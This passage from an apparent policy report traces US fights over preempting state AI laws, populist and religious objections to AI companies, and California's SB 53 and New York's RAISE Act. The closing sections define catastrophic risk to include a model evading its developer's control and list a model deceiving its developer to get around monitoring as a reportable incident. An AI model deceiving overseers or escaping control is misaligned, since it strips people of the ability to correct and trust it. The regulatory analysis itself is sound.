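Congress did not enact the ban. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy of "global AI dominance". The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including at a minimum those that make AI models alter truthful outputs and those that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The second category could matter for catastrophic risk because state laws on frontier AI rely heavily on disclosure.

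Trump also sought to tie money from the broadband programme to states' AI laws, five months after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a similar bargain. As far as federal law allowed, states with laws on the commerce secretary's list would lose access to the programme's "non-deployment" funds, which were for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to consider whether they could reserve discretionary grants for states that either had no conflicting AI law or signed a binding agreement not to enforce one while they received the money.

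The order also assigned work to two independent agencies. Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft was not to override state laws on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or on governments' own purchases and use of AI. He may have learned from the July vote that preemption had to exempt child safety. But the exceptions applied only to the proposal to Congress, so the task force could still sue over a law meant to protect children. The exceptions also did not cover laws on catastrophic risk. Under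 the order, a national framework should respect copyright, but copyright is not on the list of exceptions.

A president cannot repeal a state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and a federal agency's regulation can too if Congress has given the agency that power. An executive order instructs federal officials, who can sue a state or attach conditions to grants where Congress allows it. The state's law remains in force until a court blocks it or the state changes it. Trump's order requires officials to act "consistent with applicable law".

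For this reason, Schneier's statement that Trump had "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI went too far. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, wrote four days after the signing that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat of lawsuits and lost grants could still discourage a legislature from acting. But six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against.

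### Colorado and Minnesota

In the order, Trump had cited a Colorado act against "algorithmic discrimination" as an example of ideological bias. The act required developers and users of AI in areas such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring to disclose information and take steps against discriminatory results. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, and on 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case. That was the department's first intervention in a case over state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

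The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law would require companies to prevent even unintended differences in results between races or sexes, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. In his order, Trump had instead suggested challenging state laws because they interfered with interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal regulations, but he had also let the attorney general use any other argument.

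No judge ruled on the argument before Colorado changed its law. The state's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung then suspended enforcement until two weeks after a decision on the injunction xAI planned to request (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement centered on notices to the public. EPIC complained that it left out "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but Colorado's legislators had amended the act before, so it is hard to say how much of the retreat it caused.

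Trump had asked the FTC for a statement that was due in March, but the commissioners did not vote to seek comments on a draft until 1 July, when they approved the step 2 to 0. They argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had already repealed that law, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

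In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. A federal judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A year earlier, the 17 Republican governors had defended an Arkansas law on much the same subject. The administration was now helping a company fight the kind of protection that had made the moratorium hard for Republicans to support. Neither the Colorado case nor the Minnesota one concerned catastrophic risk.

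### Preemption at the end of 2026

By December 2026 Congress had still not passed a general law overriding state AI laws. On 20 March the White House had published the proposal that Trump ordered, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Broadband Breakfast, it was still an open question in late November whether the task force's lawsuits or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress acted.

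Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the leading House bill in July. Their earlier draft proposed three years of preemption, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The July bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep state protections for minors, which most of the moratorium's opponents had defended, but override state rules in areas central to catastrophic risk. Unlike the moratorium, it would replace those rules with federal ones.

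The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Smith expected differences between state laws to persist but thought a federal standard had become possible. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state rules and leave stronger ones in force. Companies would then still face different requirements in different states, which the moratorium's supporters had set out to prevent. Trump could also veto the bill.

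## Why the populist right opposed AI companies

The fight over preemption divided Trump's supporters. The populist right distrusts large companies and speaks for workers, families and religion. The tech right is the right-wing investors, founders and officials who want to build AI fast with little regulation. Woolf counts Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson among the populists, and Elon Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel among their opponents. The two groups had also clashed over visas for skilled foreign workers.

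Their quarrel was most open at the National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, an annual meeting of right-wing politicians and intellectuals held in Washington in early September 2025. Earlier conferences had discussed technology mainly in terms of censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). At this one, nearly half the panels dealt explicitly with technology, Nguyen reported in The Verge's *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*. Some speakers thought AI could do some good if used correctly, while others expected "civilizational suicide". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, told Nguyen that the hostility stemmed from conservatives' belief that technology companies were colluding to silence them, which he thought was accurate for a long time.

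### The populist case

The day after Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in July 2025, Greene wrote that it demanded rapid expansion "with little to no guardrails", according to Wilkins's *Trump’s Biggest Fans Furious at His Embrace of AI*. Others made more specific arguments about jobs, children, the power of the companies and the place of human beings.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told NatCon that AI could put "millions of Americans out of work". *ICYMI* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025) gives extracts from the speech, in which he cites one company head's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. In *Hawley Op-Ed* (Hawley, 2026), he added that lost wages were only part of the harm. He described work as a calling that supports a family and gives a person independence, and argued that paying people a universal basic income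 to do nothing would therefore deepen the problem. Bannon worried about people in their twenties, who need a first job to enter a profession. In *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026), he said that fear of AI was a major reason for Trump's falling approval among young voters, but he offered no evidence that separated it from other causes. The argument about jobs does not lead to concern about loss of control, because it assumes that AI will do what employers want, and do it well.

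Hawley cited internal documents in which Meta permitted its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors, and the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. He called for enforceable technical standards and serious thought about age checks. In his 2026 op-ed, he wrote that the most dangerous frontier of AI was "your child's bedroom", not the boardroom or the battlefield. A chatbot that harms a user against its developer's wishes is arguably a small failure of control, but Hawley blamed the companies' pursuit of engagement and profit. He proposed punishing the companies, which would do little about a model that its developer could not control.

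The argument about power grew out of the older grievance over censorship. Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader, said that the billionaires who had "deplatformed President Trump" now wanted to develop dangerous AI without restraint. In his closing remarks at NatCon, Bannon said he did not want people in Silicon Valley "making decisions for the American people". Hawley called the companies' aim "technocratic oligarchy". This concern differs from the fear of losing control of AI, because it assumes that the companies will control AI all too well. Even Hawley's op-ed, whose full title warns that AI will control us if we do not control it, ends with the writer C.S. Lewis's fear of "the conquest of some men by other men". People with either concern could still support the same rule, such as government approval of new models.

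The fourth argument is a religious objection to transhumanism, the belief that people can use technology to exceed human limits. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute said in the conference's first speech that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservative". Hawley told the audience that people are "creatures—not gods". Joe Allen, who has covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* programme, told Woolf that building AI was "among the most blasphemous endeavors" because developers meant to copy the human mind and then create something greater, "a de facto God". Brendan Steinhauser described the evangelical version to Woolf as a belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them.

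This argument leads most directly to concern about loss of control, since a being greater than humans might not obey them. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, made this connection at NatCon, saying that superintelligence could exterminate humanity. He called its developers "betrayers of our species" and wanted a worldwide halt to their work. He then spent most of his talk on education, work, marriage and religion because, he said, audiences often seemed unconcerned about extinction. Bannon compared Trump's approach to AI to "summoning the demon".

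However, a person can object to a rival to humanity even if it is obedient. Allen told Transformer, in *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, that he had never been convinced AI would bring collective ruin, although he thought the warnings were compelling enough to build a social movement on. The attack on transhumanism also had critics on the right, including a writer for The American Conservative who mocked speakers for calling transhumanism both boring and an existential threat.

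### The tech right's reply

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) summarises the tech right's view as the belief that AI will bring abundance, while regulation entrenches the largest companies and helps China. The argument about China is that American rules bind only American developers, so any delay they cause helps a rival. Vance had argued in Paris that rules can protect large companies from new competitors.

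Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, defended the industry at NatCon. He said that AI was a tool for enterprising American workers and did not imply "a transhumanist future". He conceded part of the religious complaint, saying that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in AGI. The Argument's *A tale of two ballrooms* recounts that Yoram Hazony, an Israeli-American philosopher, defended the alliance with "tech bros" on purely political grounds. He disliked some of them but said that no one could win elections without a coalition.

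Populists answered the argument about competition with China in two ways. Michael Toscano, who works on technology and the family, told NatCon that the race required Americans to part with everything, including "a happier future for your children and grandchildren". Bannon and Hawley accepted the contest but wanted to win it by denying China American technology. Hawley criticised the administration over sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China and introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with the country. The chip sales weakened the tech right's case, because it is hard to argue that America's lead is too fragile for safety rules but secure enough to sell China the chips. But safety rules would still burden American companies even if the US withheld the chips.

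The evidence on large companies is mixed. Microsoft and Meta supported the moratorium, which would be odd if they expected state laws to protect them from competitors. But Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that wants binding rules on companies like itself, according to Gage. Ball told Nguyen that conservatives could have a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but not if their real aim was "a religious war against technology". His objection applies much more to Miller than to Hawley's proposals on children.

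### Republican voters and governors

Republican voters were about as uneasy about AI as Democrats. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Kremer preferred to cite an AI Policy Institute poll, in which 77 per cent of Republicans and 82 per cent of Democrats wanted regulatory guardrails. Transformer, which reported both results, did not give either poll's sample size or the exact wording of the AI Policy Institute's question. The Pew question is more neutral, since few people would oppose "guardrails".

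Neither poll measured how much weight people give the issue compared with others. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, which Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure covers voters of all parties, and the question combined AI with local construction. Estimates of the faction's size are also weak. Tim Estes, whose company makes an AI product for children, told Mitchell that the parts of Trump's coalition at odds with the tech right made up more than 80 per cent of the base, but Mitchell's article gives no data to support the figure.

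Republican governors gave the populists their strongest institutional support, but for narrower reasons. Seventeen opposed the moratorium, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, criticised Trump's December 2025 order. They could take these positions without sharing Bannon's view of the technology.

### Wins and losses in Washington

The populists' clearest success was defeating the moratorium. Woolf names Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republican senators who rebelled over it.

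The populists mostly lost inside the administration. Axios reported that by November 2025 technology companies had paid millions to settle disputes with Trump and had donated to his White House ballroom, and that their executives often had dinner at the White House. That week the Justice Department approved Google's $32 billion purchase of the cybersecurity company Wiz, the kind of deal that populists had hoped Trump would stop. The December order followed, over the objections of Hawley and DeSantis.

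The populist right won some concessions. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, which summarises Washington Post reporting, says that the White House revised an executive order in 2025 after a backlash from Trump's base. In 2026 two of the tech right's main figures in government stepped back, with Sriram Krishnan leaving and David Sacks moving to an advisory position. Transformer took this as a sign of waning influence, but there is no public evidence that populist pressure caused it. Sacks also remained politically active, and by April he had launched his own AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

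Hawley still thought the party's position was undecided. In a June 2026 speech, he told Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026).

### Humans First and the letter of May 2026

Humans First, the populists' best-known organisation on AI, began with people outside their movement. Allen says he discussed the idea in summer 2025 with the heads of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that researches the risks of advanced AI. Two CAIS employees incorporated the group in January 2026, and CAIS gave it a loan. It launched publicly under that name in March, with separate left and right coalitions. Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, led the right coalition.

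Its meeting that month in a New York church brought together AI engineers, neighbours worried about electricity prices, an organiser from the left-wing Sunrise Movement, and Allen. Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks called the group "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language" on X, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

A month later Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right spoke and worked too differently to share an organisation. In Transformer's view, criticism from conservatives close to Trump also played a significant role. Allen left because he had wanted a movement outside both parties. The leader of the left coalition departed too, and by August the coalition's separate organisation was still unfinished.

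Opponents called Humans First "astroturf", a campaign that rich donors disguise as a popular movement. The charge has some basis. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Kremer said her group had taken no money from Moskovitz, but by August it had not repaid its loan from CAIS, and she would not say how large the loan was. (Transformer, which reported this, gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.) But the group's origins do not show that its supporters' anger is artificial, and the Pew poll predates the group.

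On 18 May 2026, Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser, asked him to vet the most powerful models before release. According to Axios' *Scoop*, they wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" for potentially dangerous frontier systems, which they compared to nuclear systems and aviation. They warned that such systems could help design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure and manipulate financial markets.

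The letter went further than most populist demands in 2025, because it dealt with catastrophic risk and proposed a binding rule. The passages Axios published, though, concern people misusing AI, not AI escaping control. They also resemble what AI safety groups had long said, as might be expected given who founded Humans First, so they are weak evidence that populists had reached these fears independently. The White House leaned against a binding rule. Even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval, and Kremer's side argued with Sacks over how strictly to regulate models' hacking abilities. In June, Trump signed a pared-back oversight order, which Kremer claimed as a win.

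### From vetting models to fighting data centres

Over the summer Humans First concentrated on data centres, where residents had stronger reasons to turn out than they did for a federal testing regime. In July the group held a national day of protest. At one demonstration, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people marched through smoke and heavy rain. They included Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties, and Transformer's reporter found that few knew much about Humans First beyond its name. In August Kremer announced a "Data Center Revolt" bus tour, arguing that residents were paying for wealthy companies' infrastructure (Parks 2026, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*). Kremer sits on the Republican National Committee, and Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, expected the tour to make close races harder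 for Republican candidates.

Bannon continued to demand tougher rules on AI itself. On 15 September he and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, an event in Washington organised by the Future of Life Institute. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that both attacked the industry's power but disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. Trump still wanted to speed up AI development, even as heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026).

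According to Gage, the populist right had no super PAC money of its own in the November elections. One possible exception is the Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition that includes the Heritage Foundation and planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) presented it as a critic of the industry, but Gage lists it as an ally of the tech right, and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Most Republican candidates backed by the Anthropic-funded network lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, those defeats show little about how much Republican voters cared about AI.

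## What religious leaders asked for

Most people who made religious arguments at NatCon were politicians or commentators. The pope, bishops and pastors also spoke about AI in 2025, usually more calmly. They had little formal power over the technology, although the Vatican is a state and signed the joint statement at the Paris summit. Their influence depended mainly on politicians who shared their faith or wanted their congregations' votes.

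### How the Vatican distinguishes AI from human intelligence

On 28 January 2025, two weeks before the Paris summit, the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova* ("ancient and new"), a long note on AI, with Pope Francis's approval. The note first discusses the word "intelligence". The departments thought using it for both people and machines hid an important difference.

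The departments wrote that engineers call a machine intelligent if it produces suitable responses, however it does so. A machine passes the Turing test, for example, if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. They held that human intelligence belongs to the whole person. Following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, they divided it into *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. A human being exercises both through a body and in relationships, and learns from experiences such as an illness or a reconciliation, whereas AI has no body or personal history and works by computation on data. The departments concluded that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that it is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. In a footnote, they applied this conclusion even to a future AGI that appeared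 truly intelligent.

This conclusion depends partly on Christian beliefs about the soul, and anyone who believes that thinking consists of performing certain functions will reject it. The Vatican's moral argument needs fewer assumptions. If a person's worth came from performing tasks, an unconscious patient would be worth less than a healthy worker, and a sufficiently capable machine might be worth more than either. The Vatican holds that human dignity does not depend on ability, so no advance in AI can reduce it. It also holds that only people can bear moral responsibility, so someone must answer for the use of AI at every stage of a decision.

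A system could do great harm without understanding anything in the Vatican's sense, so none of this settles whether AI is dangerous. The departments partly recognised this, writing that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans have given them, but that people's ability to control the systems "may effectively diminish" as models learn more independently. Many AI safety researchers would share the worry about control but doubt the claim about goals, since training can give a model goals its developers did not intend.

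### Weapons, work and truth

The Vatican discussed existential risk, the risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival, in its section on war. Its first concern was weapons that find and strike targets without direct human intervention. It warned that such weapons cannot make moral judgements and that they make war easier to wage, which weakens the principle that war must be a last resort. It repeated Pope Francis's call to ban their use: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

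They then argued that it is "a small step" from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that this is why some researchers speak of an existential risk. They wrote that the danger "demands serious attention", but in the next paragraph they called the misuse of AI by malicious people "more immediate and pressing". Because they linked existential risk to weapons, they said little about general-purpose models not built for war.

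The Vatican departments wrote more about work, arguing that AI often makes workers keep pace with machines and can leave them with fewer skills, constant surveillance and repetitive tasks. They also warned that human labour may lose its economic value as AI improves. The Vatican objects to this not only because of lost income but also because it regards work as a way for people to grow and take part in community life. Hawley later made a similar argument. The departments wanted AI to assist human judgement and opposed making it a goal to replace workers.

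On truth, they distinguished AI systems' unintentional errors from deepfakes, which are false images, video or audio of people that someone makes with AI. They feared that people who could no longer trust what they saw and heard would divide into groups with their own versions of the facts. They said the problem required "careful regulation".

The Vatican shares some of the American populists' religious objections. It rejects transhumanism for treating the body as an obstacle, and says that putting AI in the place of God is idolatry, in which people really worship themselves. But it also regards science and technology as part of humanity's collaboration with God. On that view, developing AI is not blasphemous in itself, although Joe Allen believes it is.

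### Leo XIV

Francis died in April 2025. On 10 May his successor, Leo XIV, told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, who had addressed the first great industrial revolution in *Rerum Novarum* (1891), an encyclical, or formal teaching letter, about the condition of workers. In the same speech, *Meeting with the College of Cardinals* (2025), he described AI as part of "another industrial revolution" that posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour".

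The pope's comparison of AI to the industrial revolution suggests that he was worried mainly about who would have work, wealth and power. The industrial revolution changed all three, but there was no risk that its machines would act against everyone's wishes, so it would be a poor comparison for superintelligence.

In his June *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*, Leo XIV (2025) repeated Francis's description of AI as "above all else a tool" and said its moral character depends largely on its users' intentions. He warned that people could use it for selfish gain or to stir up conflict. He was also concerned about its effects on children's intellectual and neurological development, and said that access to data is not the same as intelligence.

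The clearest request to governments came in July, when Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, wrote to a United Nations summit in Geneva on the pope's behalf. *Message from His Holiness Leo XIV* (Parolin, 2025) called for "regulatory frameworks centered on the human person" and for coordinated local and global governance of AI. It did not specify what the rules should require or who should enforce them.

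By December Leo was speaking more directly about power. In *Audience of the Holy Father with participants in the Conference*, Leo XIV (2025) asked how AI could serve the common good and not merely build up wealth and power "in the hands of a few". He also criticised the "paralyzing idea" that AI's development follows an inevitable path. Governments that describe AI as a race often rely on a version of that idea. Leo called for politicians, businesses, citizens and religious communities to act together, but he did not discuss competition between countries. In these four texts, neither he nor Parolin mentioned superintelligence or the possibility that AI could escape human control.

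Leo then made AI the subject of his first encyclical. The Vatican press office's announcement, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), says he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. An encyclical carries more authority in the Catholic Church than a note from Vatican departments, so the choice of form shows how important he considered the matter. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), published by the US bishops' conference (USCCB), reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch on 25 May. Church leaders had been meeting executives from companies such as Google and LinkedIn for nearly a decade, in talks called the Minerva Dialogues.

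### The evangelical letter to Trump

Eleven days after Leo explained his name, a group of mainly evangelical Christian leaders mentioned it in an open letter to Trump. Its first two signers were Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez. According to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Moore had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first presidential campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's 2017 inauguration. Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination, also signed.

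Moore, Rodriguez, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Christianity in the Age of AI*, endorsed the AI race, writing that America "must win" and that there was no alternative. They wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly", not slowing. But they said victory must not come at any cost. They wrote that the country should quickly develop tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody ...".

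The signers did not say which country America had to beat, how to tell whether a machine was controllable, or what to do if a rival built an uncontrollable one first. Their two aims are compatible only if the race can be won with limited tools. Mark Beall raised the same difficulty a month later in his testimony about two races.

The religious leaders suggested that Trump set up an advisory council, or use an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They wanted its members to include people of faith, ethicists and others without a mainly commercial motive. They also hoped the government was doing everything necessary to stop "nefarious actors" from using AI to cause harm. They did not ask for a law, a testing requirement or a limit on what companies could build.

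The Future of Life Institute hosts the letter on its website. The sentence about uncontrollable machines resembles the institute's own warnings, so it is weak evidence that evangelicals came to this fear independently. At least nine of the 32 people on the published list are connected with the Assemblies of God or Rodriguez's National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. One signer, the pastor Jeff Grenell, told Woolf he had a more everyday worry, that AI was replacing critical thought. He tells the pastors he trains to let AI write an outline but not a manuscript.

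### The Southern Baptists

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, did not adopt a resolution on AI in 2025. The eight resolutions that its delegates approved that June dealt with subjects such as sports betting, pornography, abortion pills and religious freedom (Wilkey, 2025, *Resolutions reflect SBC’s doctrinal commitments, cultural concerns at Dallas gathering*).

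The Southern Baptist Convention had passed its AI resolution two years earlier. A spokesperson told The Baptist Paper that it was the first national denomination to adopt a definitive statement on the ethics of AI (*SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI*, 2023). The resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, describes AI as something people make with abilities that God gave them, and holds that humans alone bear moral responsibility for developing and using it. The Vatican reached the same position on responsibility in 2025. The convention's policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), had published an evangelical statement on AI in 2019 with more than 70 signers, according to a later ERLC guide. Southern Baptist concern about AI therefore began before the shift toward competition and continued through it.

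The Southern Baptists' 2025 resolution against pornography touched on AI indirectly. Wilkey reported that the delegates praised the Take It Down Act, a new federal law aimed partly at sexual deepfakes. They also urged Congress and the states to ban pornography and enforce the ban with age checks and civil liability. The evangelical letter did not request binding rules with penalties like these for advanced AI.

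### Letters to Congress

In June 2025 two groups of religious leaders wrote to Congress about AI. The chairmen of several committees of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) asked for "a regulatory framework informed by ethical principles" in their *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025). The conference's announcement, *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*, lists family life, labour, healthcare, education, politics, warfare, energy and the environment among the subjects they covered.

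The other letter opposed the moratorium. Logos & Sofia (2025), a coalition of faith leaders interested in technology policy, sent it on 23 June to the leaders of both parties in both chambers. The National Association of Evangelicals joined the letter. Its *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* argued that federal and state governments both had a part in protecting people from abuse and harm. It objected that the moratorium would stop states from writing safeguards just as AI was entering schools, workplaces, hospitals and homes, and it objected more strongly to the link to broadband money.

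### How the demands compare

Dignity, work and children were the most common concerns. Leo returned to them throughout the year, and the Catholic bishops and the National Association of Evangelicals wrote about where families encounter AI. Loss of control was prominent only in the evangelical letter. The Vatican departments discussed it in one paragraph of their 117-paragraph note.

The leaders who spoke most plainly about uncontrollable AI asked for the weakest measure, an advisory council. Those who wanted rules were mostly thinking of other harms. The Vatican made the most specific demand, a ban on autonomous weapons, but it applied to only one military use. Parolin and the Catholic bishops called for regulation in general terms, while Logos & Sofia wanted Congress to leave the states free to regulate. None of these leaders proposed a binding rule aimed at loss of control of frontier AI.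 On the whole, their requests support the view that concern in 2025 was mainly about things other than loss of control.

### Influence on policy

The strongest evidence that religious leaders affected policy is the Senate's removal of the moratorium eight days after the Logos & Sofia letter. Woolf counts very religious conservatives among the moratorium's opponents, and evangelicals are a large enough part of the Republican electorate for senators to notice them. But the timing does not prove influence. Many others lobbied the same senators for reasons that overlapped heavily with the churches' concerns, so it is impossible to tell from the vote whether pastors persuaded senators or the senators already agreed.

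The evidence that the letter to Trump influenced policy is weaker. The White House's action plan, published nine weeks after the letter, included research on controlling AI systems, but for military reasons, and safety researchers had been discussing the same ideas for years.

Religious leaders visibly influenced one another. The evangelicals cited Leo's choice of name, the American bishops quoted his call for "responsibility and discernment", and Leo drew on Francis and on *Antiqua et Nova*. This made it easier for people with no technical background, including conservatives loyal to Trump, to voice concern about AI without appearing to borrow it from the left or the safety movement. In October 2025, some faith leaders, including Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised Francis on AI, went further and signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

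## State laws on frontier AI in California and New York

On 29 September 2025, three months after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, California Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act addresses risks from weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, which hardly anyone had raised in the debate over the moratorium. It leaves the protection of children, artists and workers to other laws. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first frontier AI safety law in the country.

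New York's legislature had acted sooner, passing the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, did not sign it until 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. By then she had negotiated a rewrite with legislators, and she signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that the rewrite replaced much of the original text with California's, so the two laws now share most of their wording.

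### Who and what the laws cover

Both laws apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later rounds of training count toward the total, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations at first and 2 × 10^25 in later fine-tuning exceeds the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, a condition that almost any chatbot on the internet meets.

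The definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, combines a scale of harm with a type of cause. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of three things:

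- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's rewritten act, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition. Because the harm must come from one incident, a chatbot that injured a hundred children in separate incidents would not meet it. Neither would mass unemployment or a fall in share prices. Both laws also exclude lawful federal government activity and information that is already public in a similar form.

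Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters), or tampering with them, that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is the only one of the four that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed. A developer would not normally have to tell either state that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model's weights but not yet used them.

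### What developers must do

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework covers topics including the level of capability at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that would then apply, the use of outside evaluators and the protection of unreleased weights. California asks companies to describe how they "approach" these matters, and New York asks them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them. Neither state sets that capability level or requires an outside evaluation. A company can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

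Before releasing a new model, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This last requirement may be one of the more useful provisions, since a company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

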